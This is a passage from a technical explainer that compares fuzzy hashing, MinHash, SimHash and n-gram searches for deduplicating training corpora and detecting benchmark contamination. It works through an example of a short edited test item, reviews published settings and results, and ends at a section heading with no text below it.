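The effect of an edit is therefore hard to predict from its size. Pagani and colleagues changed single comparison operators in the source code of a remote-login program, for instance from "less than" to "less than or equal". Some of these edits altered one byte of the binary, while others led the compiler to remove whole branches. ssdeep's scores ranged from 0 to 100 and sdhash's from 22 to 100. They converted TLSH's distances to the same scale, and its scores never fell below 99, because scattered changes hardly affect how often each triple occurs. On eight modified versions of two malware programs, ssdeep always scored 0, while TLSH scored between 84 and 99.

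A high TLSH score still doesn't prove a match. For *Synthetic Datasets for Program Similarity Research* (2024), Interrante-Grant, Wang and colleagues had analysts rate the similarity of pairs of programs from 0 to 1. The pairs included old and new versions of a program, the same program compiled with different settings, and separate programs written for the same purpose. ssdeep gave 93.4% of the pairs a score of zero. Nearly all the tools had a higher average error than a baseline that always answered 0.5. BinDiff, which compares code structure and how functions call one another and ignores the raw bytes, did best by a wide margin.

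All of these failures came from ordinary changes to files, and people who want to avoid detection can also defeat digests deliberately.

### Comparing code instead of bytes

One way to handle recompilation is to lift the machine code before hashing it, which means using a decompiler to translate it into an intermediate representation. This notation lies between machine code and source code and looks much the same for every processor.

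Tan (2021), in *BCD*, tried this on samples of the Mirai botnet, malware that infects devices such as routers and cameras. The samples were compiled for nine types of processor. Tan's program lifted the code, then removed processor-specific details such as register names and integer sizes. In one demonstration, a short encryption function compiled for ARM and for MIPS processors became the same four lines. The Intel x86 version was much longer, partly because the compiler had added code to guard against memory errors.

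Tan then compared 893,116 pairs of functions, of which 3,473 had the same name and so counted as true matches. Besides ssdeep and TLSH, the test included MinHash and SimHash, whose bit signatures reflect the angle between two vectors. These are the results at the settings where each method's false positive rate was closest to 5%:

| Method | Setting | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
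| MinHash | Score of 50 out of 100 | 79.1% | 6.6% |
| ssdeep | Score of 5 out of 100 | 62.5% | 5.0% |
| SimHash | Distance of 13 out of 64 | 51.6% | 4.9% |
| TLSH | Distance of 80 | 47.9% | 4.7% |

MinHash was the best by a clear margin. Tan ranks TLSH second and ssdeep last, based on results across all settings. ssdeep did poorly overall because it never found more than 62.5% of the matches, however low the threshold. With false positives at about 5%, though, it found more matches than TLSH.

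Only one pair in 257 was a true match, so even MinHash produced mostly false alarms. At a score of 50, it would flag about 2,700 true pairs and 58,700 false ones, a precision of 4.5%. That precision may be acceptable to an analyst who wants suggestions about what an unknown function does, but it is too low for an automatic test. It is also unclear how much lifting helped, because Tan did not run the hashes on the raw bytes for comparison or vary the compiler or optimisation level.

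Other tools compare functions by their structure. Slides from the security conference Botconf (2025) describe Machoc, which summarises each function by the calls it makes and by its control-flow graph, a map of the possible jumps between its parts. Machoc hashes each summary and compares two programs by the Jaccard similarity of their sets of hashes. Reordering the functions doesn't affect the similarity, and changing one function doesn't change the hashes of the others unless it alters their calls or jumps.

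*BinPro* (2017) presents a tool that matches functions in a binary to functions in source code. Its developers compiled ten applications in three ways, using two compilers and two optimisation levels. The similarity score between a binary and its own source code changed by 4.0% on average and by 9.4% at most. The largest change was smaller than the narrowest gap between the scores for the right and wrong source code. Recompilation therefore never caused a wrong match among these applications, though ten is a small sample.

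### Recompiling a program and rewording a question

A digest computed from raw bytes cannot detect that the baker item and its paraphrase about a bakery have the same solution, just as it cannot detect that two builds of a program do the same job. The numerals and names that survive a paraphrase are a little like the data in a binary, which the compiler leaves alone, but there are far fewer of them. The larger programs that sdhash matched by their data were between 528 KB and 7.9 MB, while the two versions of the baker item share hardly more than the word "loaves" and the numeral 9.

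Compiling a program and rewording a test question change the original in different ways. A compiler follows fixed rules and has to preserve what the program does, so a decompiler can reverse many of its choices, as with the ARM and MIPS versions of the encryption function. A person who rewords a question follows no such rules and may change the sentence structure, the order of the facts or the whole story. Rewording is more like two programmers writing separate programs for the same task. Interrante-Grant and colleagues included such pairs, using different contestants' solutions to the same programming contest problems, and BinDiff did worst on this category.

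Text is easier to match than machine code in one respect. A light edit to a question changes only the edited bytes, because text has no addresses elsewhere that need adjusting.

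## How do MinHash and SimHash find near-duplicate text in a large corpus?

Digests such as ssdeep and TLSH are computed from raw bytes, because a forensic tool has to handle any file. A training corpus is text, so a program can work with words and ignore formatting. But the *Olmo 3* corpus still had 12.7 billion documents after exact deduplication. They form about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs, far too many to compare one by one.

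MinHash and SimHash are forms of locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) that find similar documents while comparing only a tiny share of the pairs. MinHash grew out of work on the index of AltaVista, a 1990s search engine. It is now by far the most popular way to deduplicate the training text of language models, according to *LSHBloom* (Khan, Underwood and colleagues, 2025).

### The locality-sensitive property

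Two inputs collide when they receive the same hash. In 1998, Indyk and Motwani, in *Approximate Nearest Neighbors*, proposed hash functions for which a collision is much more likely between similar objects than between dissimilar ones. Any single function either gives two texts the same value or doesn't, so the probability comes from drawing the function at random from a family of functions. A family is locality-sensitive for a similarity measure if there are two levels of similarity, $s_1 > s_2$, and two probabilities, $p_1 > p_2$, such that

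$\text{sim}(x,y) \ge s_1 \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr[h(x)=h(y)] \ge p_1$

$\text{sim}(x,y) \le s_2 \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr[h(x)=h(y)] \le p_2$

Charikar (2002), in *Similarity Estimation Techniques from Rounding Algorithms*, uses a stricter definition, in which the probability of a collision equals the similarity:

$\Pr[h(x)=h(y)] = \text{sim}(x,y)$

With either definition, a program can store texts in a table under their hash values. To find the neighbours of a new text, it computes that text's hash and reads only the texts stored under the same value. ssdeep and TLSH don't allow this directly, because similar files get digests that are similar but rarely identical.

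Some similarity measures have no family of the stricter kind. One is the overlap coefficient, which divides the number of shared elements by the size of the smaller set. For a short test item and a long web page, this is the containment of the item in the page. Charikar proves this impossibility with three small sets, and the same argument applies to web pages. Suppose a page contains two test items that share no elements. Each item has an overlap of 1 with the page, so it must always collide with the page. The two items must then always collide with each other, but their overlap is 0, so they should never collide. Jaccard similarity does have a family of the stricter kind, which is MinHash.

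### How MinHash estimates Jaccard similarity

Broder's *On the resemblance and containment of documents* (1997) describes how to reduce a document to a small sketch from which a program can estimate its similarity to any other document. The program first removes details that should not affect the comparison, such as capitalization, punctuation and formatting commands, and then lists the document's shingles of *n* words. It estimates the Jaccard similarity *J* of two documents' sets of shingles.

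The baker item and the version with "day" in place of "morning" each have 16 three-word shingles. The changed word belongs to three of them, so three shingles occur only in the original ("loaves each morning", "each morning and", "morning and sells") and three only in the edited version. The two versions share the other 13, so the union has 13 + 3 + 3 = 19 shingles, and *J* is 13/19, or about 0.68.

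MinHash applies a random hash function to every shingle and keeps only the smallest value for each text. To see how often the two texts have the same minimum, consider all 19 shingles together. If the function behaves randomly, each of them is equally likely to have the smallest value of all. In 13 cases out of 19, the winner is a shingle that both texts contain, so it supplies the minimum for both. In the other 6 cases, the winner occurs in only one text, and the other text has a larger minimum. The minima therefore agree with probability 13/19. The same reasoning holds for any two sets:

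$\Pr[\min h(A) = \min h(B)] = \dfrac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = J(A,B)$

One minimum gives only a yes or a no, so the program repeats the process with *k* different hash functions. The *k* minima form the document's signature, and the share of positions at which two signatures agree is an estimate of *J*. Its standard error, as Dahir (2026), in *SomaliWeb v1*, gives it, is

$\sigma = \sqrt{J(1-J)/k}$

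With 112 hash functions and a true *J* of 0.68, the standard error is 0.044, and halving it would take four times as many functions. Broder thought 100 samples reasonable for practical use and 200 "more than enough". The standard error doesn't depend on the document's length, so a signature for a whole book can be as small as one for a paragraph.

Broder's own sketch differs slightly. Like LZJD, it uses one hash function and keeps the *s* smallest values. Keeping one minimum from each of many functions suits large corpora better, because a program can then split the signature into parts and use each part as a separate key.

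If each shingle is a single word, two documents that use the same words in a different order have a similarity of 1. Longer shingles preserve more of the order, but Broder warns that a large size may be oversensitive to small alterations, since changing one token affects *n* shingles, where *n* is the number of tokens in each shingle.

### Banding

Signatures make each comparison fast, but they don't reduce the number of pairs to compare. Broder points out in *Identifying and Filtering Near-Duplicate Documents* that a search engine only needs to know whether the similarity of two pages exceeds a threshold, not its exact value. Banding makes use of this by dividing each signature into *b* bands of *r* values, usually called rows, and turning each band into a key. Two documents become a candidate pair if they have the same key for at least one band.

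The probability of this follows in four steps. Two documents agree on one row with probability *J*. They agree on all *r* rows of a band with probability $J^r$, so they differ somewhere in that band with probability $1 - J^r$. They differ somewhere in every band with probability $(1 - J^r)^b$. The probability that at least one band matches is therefore

$P(J) = 1 - (1 - J^r)^b$

Adding rows makes each band harder to match, while adding bands gives a pair more chances. Indyk and Motwani used the same construction in general form, joining several hashes into one key and keeping several tables of keys. It turns a gradual rise in probability into a steep one. These are the values for a common setting, 14 bands of 8 rows:

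| Jaccard similarity | One minimum agrees | At least one of 14 bands agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 5% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 21% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 56% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 92% |
| 0.9 | 90% | over 99.9% |

The curve is steepest near $(1/b)^{1/r}$, which is 0.72 here. Pairs with similarity well above that value nearly always become candidates. Pairs well below it seldom do, which avoids most of the comparisons in a corpus with billions of unrelated pairs.

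Many programs then check whether each candidate pair's similarity meets a threshold, often 0.8. Dahir's program computes the exact Jaccard similarity of the two sets of shingles. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (Alrashed and Orabona, 2025) compares the full signatures instead, which is faster but leaves some sampling error.

Both programs next join matching pairs into clusters and keep one document from each. But two documents that are both near-duplicates of a third may not be near-duplicates of each other. Broder gives the example of a paper that goes through many drafts. Each draft closely resembles the next, but version 100 is probably quite far from version 1. A cluster can therefore contain documents that would not match directly, and deduplication may delete a document that is linked to the kept one only through others in the cluster.

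### One changed word

The light edit of the baker item changes one word out of 18 and leaves the problem the same. With 3-word shingles, *J* is 0.68, and the pair has about a 50% chance of becoming a candidate under 14 bands of 8 rows. With 5-word shingles, each version has 14 shingles, five of which contain the changed word. The versions share 9 of 19 distinct shingles, so *J* is 0.47 and the chance falls to 3.5%. A pair with a *J* of 0.8 would have a 92% chance of becoming a candidate.

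Even if the light edit reaches the final check, a threshold of 0.8 rejects it in both cases. If that check uses an estimate from 112 hashes, the 3-word version will pass by chance well under 1% of the time.

The cause is the length of the text. Suppose a text has *m* words and no repeated shingles, and somebody changes one word that is not near either end to a word that the text doesn't otherwise contain. The change removes *n* shingles and adds *n* new ones, so

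$J = \dfrac{m - 2n + 1}{m + 1}$

With one word changed, a text needs at least 10*n* − 1 words for *J* to reach 0.8. That is 29 words with 3-word shingles and 49 words with 5-word shingles, and the baker item is too short for either. One changed word can therefore make banding miss a short test item. In a page of 1,000 words, the same edit leaves *J* at 0.99, and banding is practically certain to find the pair.

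The choice of shingle matters as much as the threshold. These figures are for the same edit, again with 14 bands of 8 rows:

| Shingle | Shared / union | *J* | Chance of becoming a candidate | Reaches 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 17 / 19 | 0.89 | over 99% | Yes |
| 3 characters | 70 / 83 | 0.84 | 98% | Yes |
| 5 characters | 69 / 87 | 0.79 | 91% | Just misses |
| 3 words | 13 / 19 | 0.68 | 50% | No |
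| 5 words | 9 / 19 | 0.47 | 3.5% | No |

With smaller shingles, the edit lowers *J* less, but unrelated texts also look more alike, since most English texts share many short words and letter combinations. No choice of shingle separates harmless edits from important ones. With word shingles, changing "9" to "8" gives exactly the same *J* as changing "morning" to "day", even though only the first edit changes the problem's answer.

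This weakness does little harm to deduplication, because builders seldom keep such short documents. Dahir, for instance, discards documents of fewer than 50 words before hashing. With 3-word shingles, changing one word in a 50-word document still leaves *J* at about 0.88. The weakness matters when someone uses a deduplication program with its usual settings to compare test items with short passages. Comparing an item with a whole page works no better. The baker item and a long page that quotes it have a *J* of 0.008, so with 14 bands of 8 rows they have practically no chance of becoming a candidate pair.

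### SimHash

SimHash represents a text as a vector instead of a set. In the simplest version, each coordinate is the number of times a particular vocabulary word occurs in the text. The vectors of two texts point in the same direction if the texts use the same words in the same proportions, and are at right angles if the texts have no words in common.

Charikar's method draws a random vector $\mathbf{r}$, each of whose coordinates comes from a normal distribution, and reduces a text's vector $\mathbf{u}$ to a single bit:

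$h(\mathbf{u}) = 1 \text{ if } \mathbf{r} \cdot \mathbf{u} \ge 0, \text{ otherwise } 0$

In geometric terms, $\mathbf{r}$ defines a hyperplane through the origin, and the bit records on which side of it the text lies. Two texts get different bits only if the hyperplane passes between them. Seen in the plane that contains both vectors, the hyperplane is a line through the origin at a random angle. The line can have any direction within half a turn, or π radians, and it separates the vectors for a range of directions as wide as the angle θ between them. It follows that

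$\Pr[h(\mathbf{u}) = h(\mathbf{v})] = 1 - \dfrac{\theta}{\pi}$

Repeating this with many random vectors gives a signature of many bits, and the share of bits that differ is an estimate of θ/π. Texts with no words in common still agree on about half their bits, because θ is then π/2. For two sets *A* and *B*, with no account of repetitions, the angle is

$\theta = \arccos \dfrac{|A \cap B|}{\sqrt{|A| \, |B|}}$

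The original baker item and its light edit each have 18 distinct words and share 17 of them. The cosine is 17/18, the angle is about 19 degrees, and the two SimHash signatures should agree on 89% of their bits. Practical thresholds are higher. In the large test described below, two pages had to agree on at least 372 of 384 bits, or 97%. The original and its light edit would agree on about 343 and have almost no chance of reaching 372. A text with no repeated words needs to be about 200 words long before a one-word change leaves the expected agreement at 372. Short texts are therefore a problem for SimHash too, although when it works on single words, a one-word change doesn't alter several overlapping shingles.

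A SimHash built from single words ignores word order, so two texts with the same words in a different order get identical signatures. It accounts for how often a word occurs, whereas MinHash treats a shingle that occurs fifty times like one that occurs once.

### A test on 1.6 billion web pages

*Finding Near-Duplicate Web Pages* (Henzinger, 2006) compared the two methods on 1.6 billion pages from Google's crawler, after removing exact duplicates. Each method used 48 bytes per page. The MinHash version used shingles of 8 words and 84 minima in six groups of 14, and it reported a pair if at least two groups matched. This rule is strict, since a pair with a *J* of 0.8 has less than a 3% chance of passing, and even a pair with a *J* of 0.95 has only an 88% chance. The SimHash version used 384 bits and reported a pair if at least 372 of them matched. Henzinger chose that threshold so that both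 methods would find about the same number of correct pairs.

MinHash reported 1.8 billion pairs and SimHash 1.6 billion. A person then judged random samples of 1,910 and 1,872 pairs. To count as correct, two pages could differ only in trivial ways, such as a timestamp, a visitor count or the page's own address. The table gives the share of sampled pairs that were correct:

| Pairs | MinHash | SimHash |
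|---|---|---|
| All | 38% | 50% |
| Both pages on the same site | 34% | 36% |
| Pages on different sites | 86% | 90% |

SimHash had better overall precision mostly because a smaller share of its pairs came from within one site. Both methods had high precision on pairs from different sites and low precision on pairs from the same site, but same-site pairs made up 92% of MinHash's results and 74% of SimHash's. The person judging also marked more of SimHash's pairs as undecided (23% against 9%), mainly web forms that differed only in values a visitor could erase.

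Most of the errors came from boilerplate, text that every page of a site repeats around a small part that differs. In one genetics database, pages of 200 to 400 words differed in only 10 to 30 consecutive words. MinHash often wrongly reported these pages as duplicates, because differences that are close together change relatively few shingles. SimHash almost never did. In a British business directory, about 1,000 words were the same on every page, and only one to five scattered words, including the telephone number, were different. SimHash wrongly reported such pages as duplicates because so few words barely change its fingerprint. MinHash reported none of these pairs in the sample, because each isolated difference changes up to eight shingles.

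Henzinger therefore combined the methods by taking the pairs MinHash found and discarding those whose SimHash values agreed on too few bits. This raised precision to 79% and kept 79% of the correct pairs MinHash had found. Nobody can check all pairs among 1.6 billion pages, so the study doesn't give the recall of any method.

The precision figures depend on a strict definition of a duplicate, under which two shop pages with the same template but different products are a false match. Someone removing repetitive text from a training corpus might still want to remove one of them. The strict definition is better suited to test items, because many benchmark questions also share a template and differ only in a small part.

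### Settings in recent corpora

In the first large run of MinHash, which was small by present standards, Broder and colleagues clustered 30 million web pages at a similarity threshold of 0.5. They found 3.6 million clusters containing 12.3 million of the pages. Most builders of recent corpora aim for a threshold near 0.8, but they differ widely in how many hashes they compute.

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes an unusually compute-intensive setting of 9,000 hashes per document. It flags 76% of pairs with a *J* of 0.75 and 99.4% of pairs with a *J* of 0.8, which is consistent with 450 bands of 20 rows. *Olmo 3* used 26 bands of 11 rows, or 286 hashes. Alrashed and Orabona used 14 bands of 8 rows on Arabic, Turkish and Hindi text, with 5-character shingles. Dahir used 16 bands of 4 rows on Somali text, with 3-word shingles.

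The next table applies the banding formula to all four settings. The last two columns show how each would treat the light edit of the baker item if the shingles were 3 or 5 words long:

| Corpus | Bands × rows | *J* = 0.8 | Light edit, 3-word shingles | Light edit, 5-word shingles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* | 450 × 20 | over 99% | 20% | 0.01% |
| *Olmo 3* | 26 × 11 | 90% | 33% | 0.7% |
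| Alrashed and Orabona | 14 × 8 | 92% | 50% | 3.5% |
| Dahir | 16 × 4 | over 99.9% | 98% | 56% |

The setting with the most hashes is the least likely of the four to detect the light edit. The extra hashes make its curve steeper, so it misses fewer pairs at 0.8 but also admits fewer below it. Dahir's four-row bands let through a great many pairs below 0.8, including about 64% of those with a *J* of 0.5. Dahir's printed probabilities are slightly lower than the formula gives. The extra pairs add little work in a corpus of a million documents, and the exact check then removes those below 0.8, including the light edit.

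These settings remove a lot of text. MinHash cut the *Olmo 3* corpus from 12.7 billion documents to 9.8 billion. Alrashed and Orabona merged several public corpora for each language and lost between 41% and 45% of their tokens, largely because different research groups had collected the same pages. They treat this overlap as a sign of quality, because a page that several groups independently kept is more likely to be worth training on. Their method keeps one copy of each duplicated page, and the most duplicated pages are the most certain to stay in the corpus.

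The *Olmo 3* team also had to limit its use of computing resources, so it split the documents into 32 parts and ran MinHash on each part separately. This stage could not match near-duplicates in different parts. A later stage used suffix arrays, sorted indexes of every position in the text, to find and remove long repeated strings. It can catch a paragraph shared by two otherwise different pages, which a comparison of whole documents cannot.

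### What newer systems change about the cost

Banding is much faster than comparing every pair. In *FOLD*, Bore, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on 3 million web pages, looking for pairs with an estimated *J* of at least 0.7. Comparing every pair of signatures took five days, while a standard MinHash program with banding took two hours and found 92% of the duplicates. But the tables of band keys grow with the corpus, and builders keep adding data that they must check against everything they already have. Three recent systems reduce this work while still using shingle overlap to identify near-duplicates.

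LSHBloom replaces each band's table with a Bloom filter, the row of bits that sdhash also uses. The filter records that some earlier document had a certain key, without storing the key. On 39 million scientific papers, Khan and colleagues cut the time from over 37 hours to 3 and the disk space from over 200 GB to 11 GB. The filter produces false matches at a small, adjustable rate. It also can't identify the earlier document, so LSHBloom can't compare the pair and treats any matching band as proof of duplication. This is good enough for discarding documents, but it would be awkward for an investigator who wants to see which page contains a test item.

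Khan and colleagues also tested different settings on papers they had extracted from PDFs with different programs or cut short at random. Single-word shingles with a threshold of 0.5, well below the usual 0.8, gave the best balance of precision and recall, though recall was still between 0.7 and 0.9. Long papers on different subjects use different vocabulary, so single words are more useful for finding duplicates among them than among short arithmetic questions.

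PUFFER keeps the exact keys but stores them in sorted files on disk, which a program searches by repeatedly halving the range. Yang, Aldape and Millidge report in *PUFFER* (2026) that this takes 128 bytes per document with 16 bands, compared with about 6.5 KB for an ordinary table in memory. They indexed a billion documents in 1.75 hours, not counting the time spent making shingles and computing keys. The ordinary table exceeded their 900 GiB memory limit after 174 million documents. They have since used the system on more than 30 billion documents. It can also withdraw a whole dataset from the index, for example after a legal complaint, without rebuilding the rest. Like LSHBloom, it removes a document as soon as one band matches, with no final check of *J*.

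FOLD replaces bands with a graph that links each document to its nearest neighbours. To find a new document's duplicates, it moves from neighbour to neighbour towards the most similar documents. In a test on 3 million pages, a standard graph index that used Jaccard similarity directly found only 51% of the duplicates, because too many tied scores left the search with no basis for choosing the next document. To break the ties, Bore and colleagues changed how the index represents documents. At 30 million documents, FOLD processed up to eight times as many documents per second as the banding systems and found 94% to 97% of the duplicates those systems found.

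## How is a training corpus searched for test items?

Even the faster versions of MinHash compare whole documents. A test item usually appears inside a longer document, such as a forum thread, a blog post about AI models or a file of exercises. A search for test items therefore has to check whether a document contains the item, regardless of the document's length.

### Why comparing whole documents fails

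A page that quotes the baker item in full still has a very low Jaccard similarity to it. For a page of 1,000 words with no repeated three-word shingles, the similarity is 16/998, or 0.016.

No choice of shingle or hash function gets around this, because the sizes of the two texts limit *J*. The shared shingles cannot outnumber those of the smaller set *A*, and the union is at least as large as the larger set *B*, so

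$J(A,B) \le |A| \, / \, |B|$

The baker item could reach a *J* of 0.8 only if the page had at most 20 shingles, which is enough for the item and four more words.

If a program knows the sizes of both sets, it can work out the containment from *J*:

$C(A,B) = \dfrac{J}{1+J} \cdot \dfrac{|A|+|B|}{|A|}$

Ordinary MinHash signatures estimate containment far too roughly when *J* is small. Suppose a page quotes the entire item, so the true containment is 1, and *J* is 0.016. With 112 hash functions, fewer than two minima agree on average. One agreement gives an estimated containment of 0.56, two give 1.11 and three give 1.65. In about 16% of cases no minimum agrees, and the estimate is 0.

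In *INFUSER* (2026), a paper about training models to reason, the researchers compared 800 science questions with 2.15 million instruction records released by the Olmo team. They found no pair with an estimated Jaccard similarity or containment of 0.8 or more, and they had already thought overlap unlikely. The result is evidence against close copies of whole items, but the check could have missed a record that repeated a question without its answer options, because the researchers had joined each question to its options and reference answer.

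Another option is to cut each page into passages about as long as the test item and compare those with the item. But a page of 1,000 words has 983 runs of 18 words, and each would need its own signature, which takes more computation than necessary.

### Looking up n-grams

A benchmark is tiny compared with a corpus, so developers usually index the benchmark. A program splits every test item into n-grams, hashes each one, and stores the hash in a table with the name of the item. It then reads the corpus once, hashes the n-grams of each document, and looks them up in the table. If enough of an item's n-grams appear in one document, the program flags the document.

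A 1,000-word page has 993 runs of eight words and needs 993 lookups, whether the table holds one test item or a million. The program does not need signatures or banding because the work grows with the length of the corpus, not with the number of pairs of pages and test items.

The hashes in this table are exact, so changing one word in an n-gram gives it an unrelated hash, just as with SHA-256. The search tolerates edits only because it splits the item into many n-grams, and an edit leaves some of them unchanged.

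A builder looking for exam questions needs to divide the number of matching n-grams by the number in the question, rather than the number in the document. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a filter that uses the document's total, discarding a document if at least 80% of its 13-grams occur in the test data. The page that quotes the baker item would pass this filter, because only six of its 988 runs of 13 words, or 0.6%, come from the item. When the researchers ran the filter on RedPajama, a public training corpus, it removed 2% of the files from GitHub but none of the 476 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The filter suited their purpose because their test sets consisted of ordinary documents.

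For *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team modified decon, a tool from the Olmo 3 developers. The tool looks for a run of tokens that a document shares with a test question, then extends the match token by token. The team raised the length of the initial run from the default five tokens to eight. The tool treats the question, the answer and any accompanying passage as separate parts, so a document with only the question scores lower than one with the whole item. Rare n-grams add more to the score, and shorter items need closer matches. The team removed every document that scored 0.85 or higher.

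Weighting by rarity reduces false matches on stock phrases. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes another way to reduce them. Phi-4's developers treated a shared 13-gram as contamination but tried to ignore 13-grams that are common everywhere, such as "a i only b ii only c iii only d ii and iii". If no 13-gram matched, they divided the number of shared 7-grams by the number of 7-grams in the smaller text. When a short question is compared with a long page, this ratio is the containment of the question in the page.

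The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), which covers a model for computer security, describes a search that uses 8-grams. The developers flagged a test item if more than half of its tokens matched a training passage.

Some searches use characters instead of words. In *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) searched a corpus for exact copies of every 50-character string that begins at the start of a word in a test item. They call an item "dirty" if the corpus contains at least 80% of these strings, "suspicious" if it contains between 20% and 80%, and "clean" below that. The matches can be in different documents, but 50 characters seldom match by accident.

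### The light edit under these rules

The light edit of the baker item replaces "morning", the seventh of its 18 words, with "day". This leaves six unchanged words before it and 11 after it, and an n-gram still matches only if it fits inside one of these stretches. None of the item's six 13-grams fits, but four of its eleven 8-grams fit inside the longer stretch.

The longest string of characters that the two versions share runs from the space after the changed word to the question mark. It has 48 characters, two fewer than a 50-character rule requires. The following table treats each word as one token, and its first row is the rule that Reflection used for its Beam model:

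| Rule for flagging | What survives the edit | Does the rule catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| At least 30% of the item's 13-grams match | 0 of 6 | No |
| 8-gram score of at least 0.85 | 4 of 11 | Probably not |
| 8-grams cover more than half of the item | 11 of 18 words | Yes |
| Share of 7-grams exceeds a threshold | 5 of 12 | Only if the threshold is below 42% |
| At least 20% of 50-character strings match | 0 of 7 | No |

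An exact copy would score 100% on every row. One harmless change takes the first and last rules from a perfect score to zero.

The two 8-gram rules give different results because one measures the share of 8-grams that survive, while the other measures the share of the item's words that those 8-grams cover. The four surviving 8-grams are only 36% of the total, and the extra weight for rare n-grams is unlikely to raise that to 85%. But they overlap, and together they cover the last 11 words of the item, which is 61% of it.

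Counting covered words can give a higher score to an edit that changes a problem's answer than to a harmless one. Changing the 9 to an 8 changes the answer, but this edit falls nearer the middle, with nine words before it and eight after it. Three 8-grams survive, and together they cover every word except the changed one. The altered problem therefore scores 94%, while the harmless edit scores 61%. As with MinHash, the score depends on where an edit falls and not on what it does to the problem.

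If one word changes in a question of at least 2*n* words, at least one *n*-gram survives, because at least *n* unchanged words remain on one side of the change. This guarantee requires 26 words for 13-grams and 16 for 8-grams. Shorter *n*-grams make a search more tolerant of edits, and nine of the baker item's fourteen 5-grams survive the light edit. But shorter *n*-grams also match by accident more often.

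### What developers disclose

Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed the decontamination procedures that developers had disclosed for nine models or model families. Nearly all the procedures match strings:

| Model | Disclosed method |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 13-grams |
| GPT-4 | Substrings |
| Llama 3 | Exact matches |
| Qwen | 13-grams |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 13-grams |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10-grams |
| Gemini 2.5 | n-grams of unstated length, and an unnamed semantic method |
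| Olmo 3 | 13-grams, followed by further checks if one matches |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Exact matches, substrings and 20-grams |

None of the nine reported using MinHash at this stage. A likely reason is that they needed to measure containment, which MinHash estimates badly for short items. Olmo 3's developers, at least, were familiar with MinHash, since they had used it to deduplicate the same corpus.

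These procedures are also hard to determine exactly. For Olmo 3, the survey by Spiesberger and colleagues lists 13-grams, but the K2 Team, which used the same tool, gives the tool's default as 5-grams. Developers seldom publish every setting, and the length of the n-gram alone doesn't determine what a search will find. A rule that flags any shared 10-gram would catch the light edit, since two of the item's nine 10-grams survive, but a rule that requires half of them to match would miss it.

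A search for long n-grams can miss even an exact copy of a short question. The baker item has 18 words and two punctuation marks, so it may contain one 20-gram or none, depending on how a model splits text into tokens. Developers who use 20-grams need a second check for such short items, like the one in the Claude Opus 4.5 procedure.

The newest model in the survey came out in November 2025. According to Spiesberger and colleagues, newer releases tended to leave out the subject or refer readers to older reports, so the survey can't show what the developers of the leading models do now. The two detailed accounts from 2026, by the K2 Team and Reflection, both describe n-gram searches.

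The K2 Team's account is unusually complete. The team scanned its corpus for all 208 benchmarks in its registry, but removed matching documents only for the 18 benchmarks on which it reports scores. Anyone who tests the models on one of the others has no such protection. For those 18, the number of matches varied widely:

| Benchmark | Matches | Documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 117,227 | 66,296 |
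| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 5,218 | 966 |
| Causal judgement, from BIG-Bench Hard | 565 | 32 |
| HumanEval+ (short programming tasks) | 353 | 341 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0 | 0 |

A match is one test item in one document. GSM8K averages more than five matches per matching document and causal judgement almost 18, so some of these documents must reproduce whole stretches of a benchmark. Most HumanEval+ matches are the only one in their document. The team deleted each matching document entirely and logged the deletion, which lets outsiders check the results.

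### Indexing the corpus instead

An index of test items is quick to build, but each new benchmark requires reading the whole corpus again. Xu and colleagues therefore indexed the corpus instead, so that anyone can look up any string.

Xu and colleagues' index builds on the suffix array, which the Olmo 3 team also used for deduplication. A suffix array sorts the positions in a text by what follows them, so all occurrences of a string are listed together and a program can find them without reading through the text. A full suffix array takes several times as much space as the text itself, so Xu and colleagues used a compressed version, the FM-index, which keeps only every 32nd entry along with a rearranged and compressed copy of the text. The program recovers the missing entries when it needs them, which makes lookups slower but reduces the index to 44% of the size of the corpus. Xu and colleagues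 indexed 46 terabytes of text in the equivalent of 50 days on one machine.

They then checked 24 benchmarks, using up to 1,000 test items from each. These are the shares of dirty items for six of them. The Pile and DCLM-baseline are training corpora with text up to 2020 and 2022, and the last two columns are raw Common Crawl snapshots from early 2025:

| Benchmark | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | First crawl | Second crawl |
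|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 13.2% | 27.7% | 13.5% | 9.0% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.4% | 32.6% | 11.9% | 4.0% |
| GSM8K | 0% | 0.2% | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0% | 0% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| SWE-bench | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 2.8% | 40.1% | 2.7% | 33.0% |

The rates depend as much on the corpus as on the benchmark. SQuAD's rate was 2.7% in one crawl and 33.0% in the next. For reading tests, Xu and colleagues searched for the passage and not the question, so SQuAD's high rates don't show that the questions were in the corpus. Its passages come from Wikipedia and can appear in a crawl without the questions. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a rate of 10% means three problems.

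A language model then sorted the dirty items by what the matching documents contained. It judged 1% to 3% of them to be false matches, mostly very short questions such as "Where do you buy vegetables?", which appeared in an unrelated dialogue. In 58% to 83% of cases, depending on the corpus, the document had both the question and the correct answer in the form the benchmark uses. In another 11% to 30%, it had the question but no answer.

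These results suggest high precision, but they don't measure recall. The search is case-sensitive and requires exact matches, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss items whose text differs slightly. The baker item with "day" in place of "morning" would count as clean, so the percentages are best read as minimum rates.

### The puzzles that stayed in Olmo 3's data

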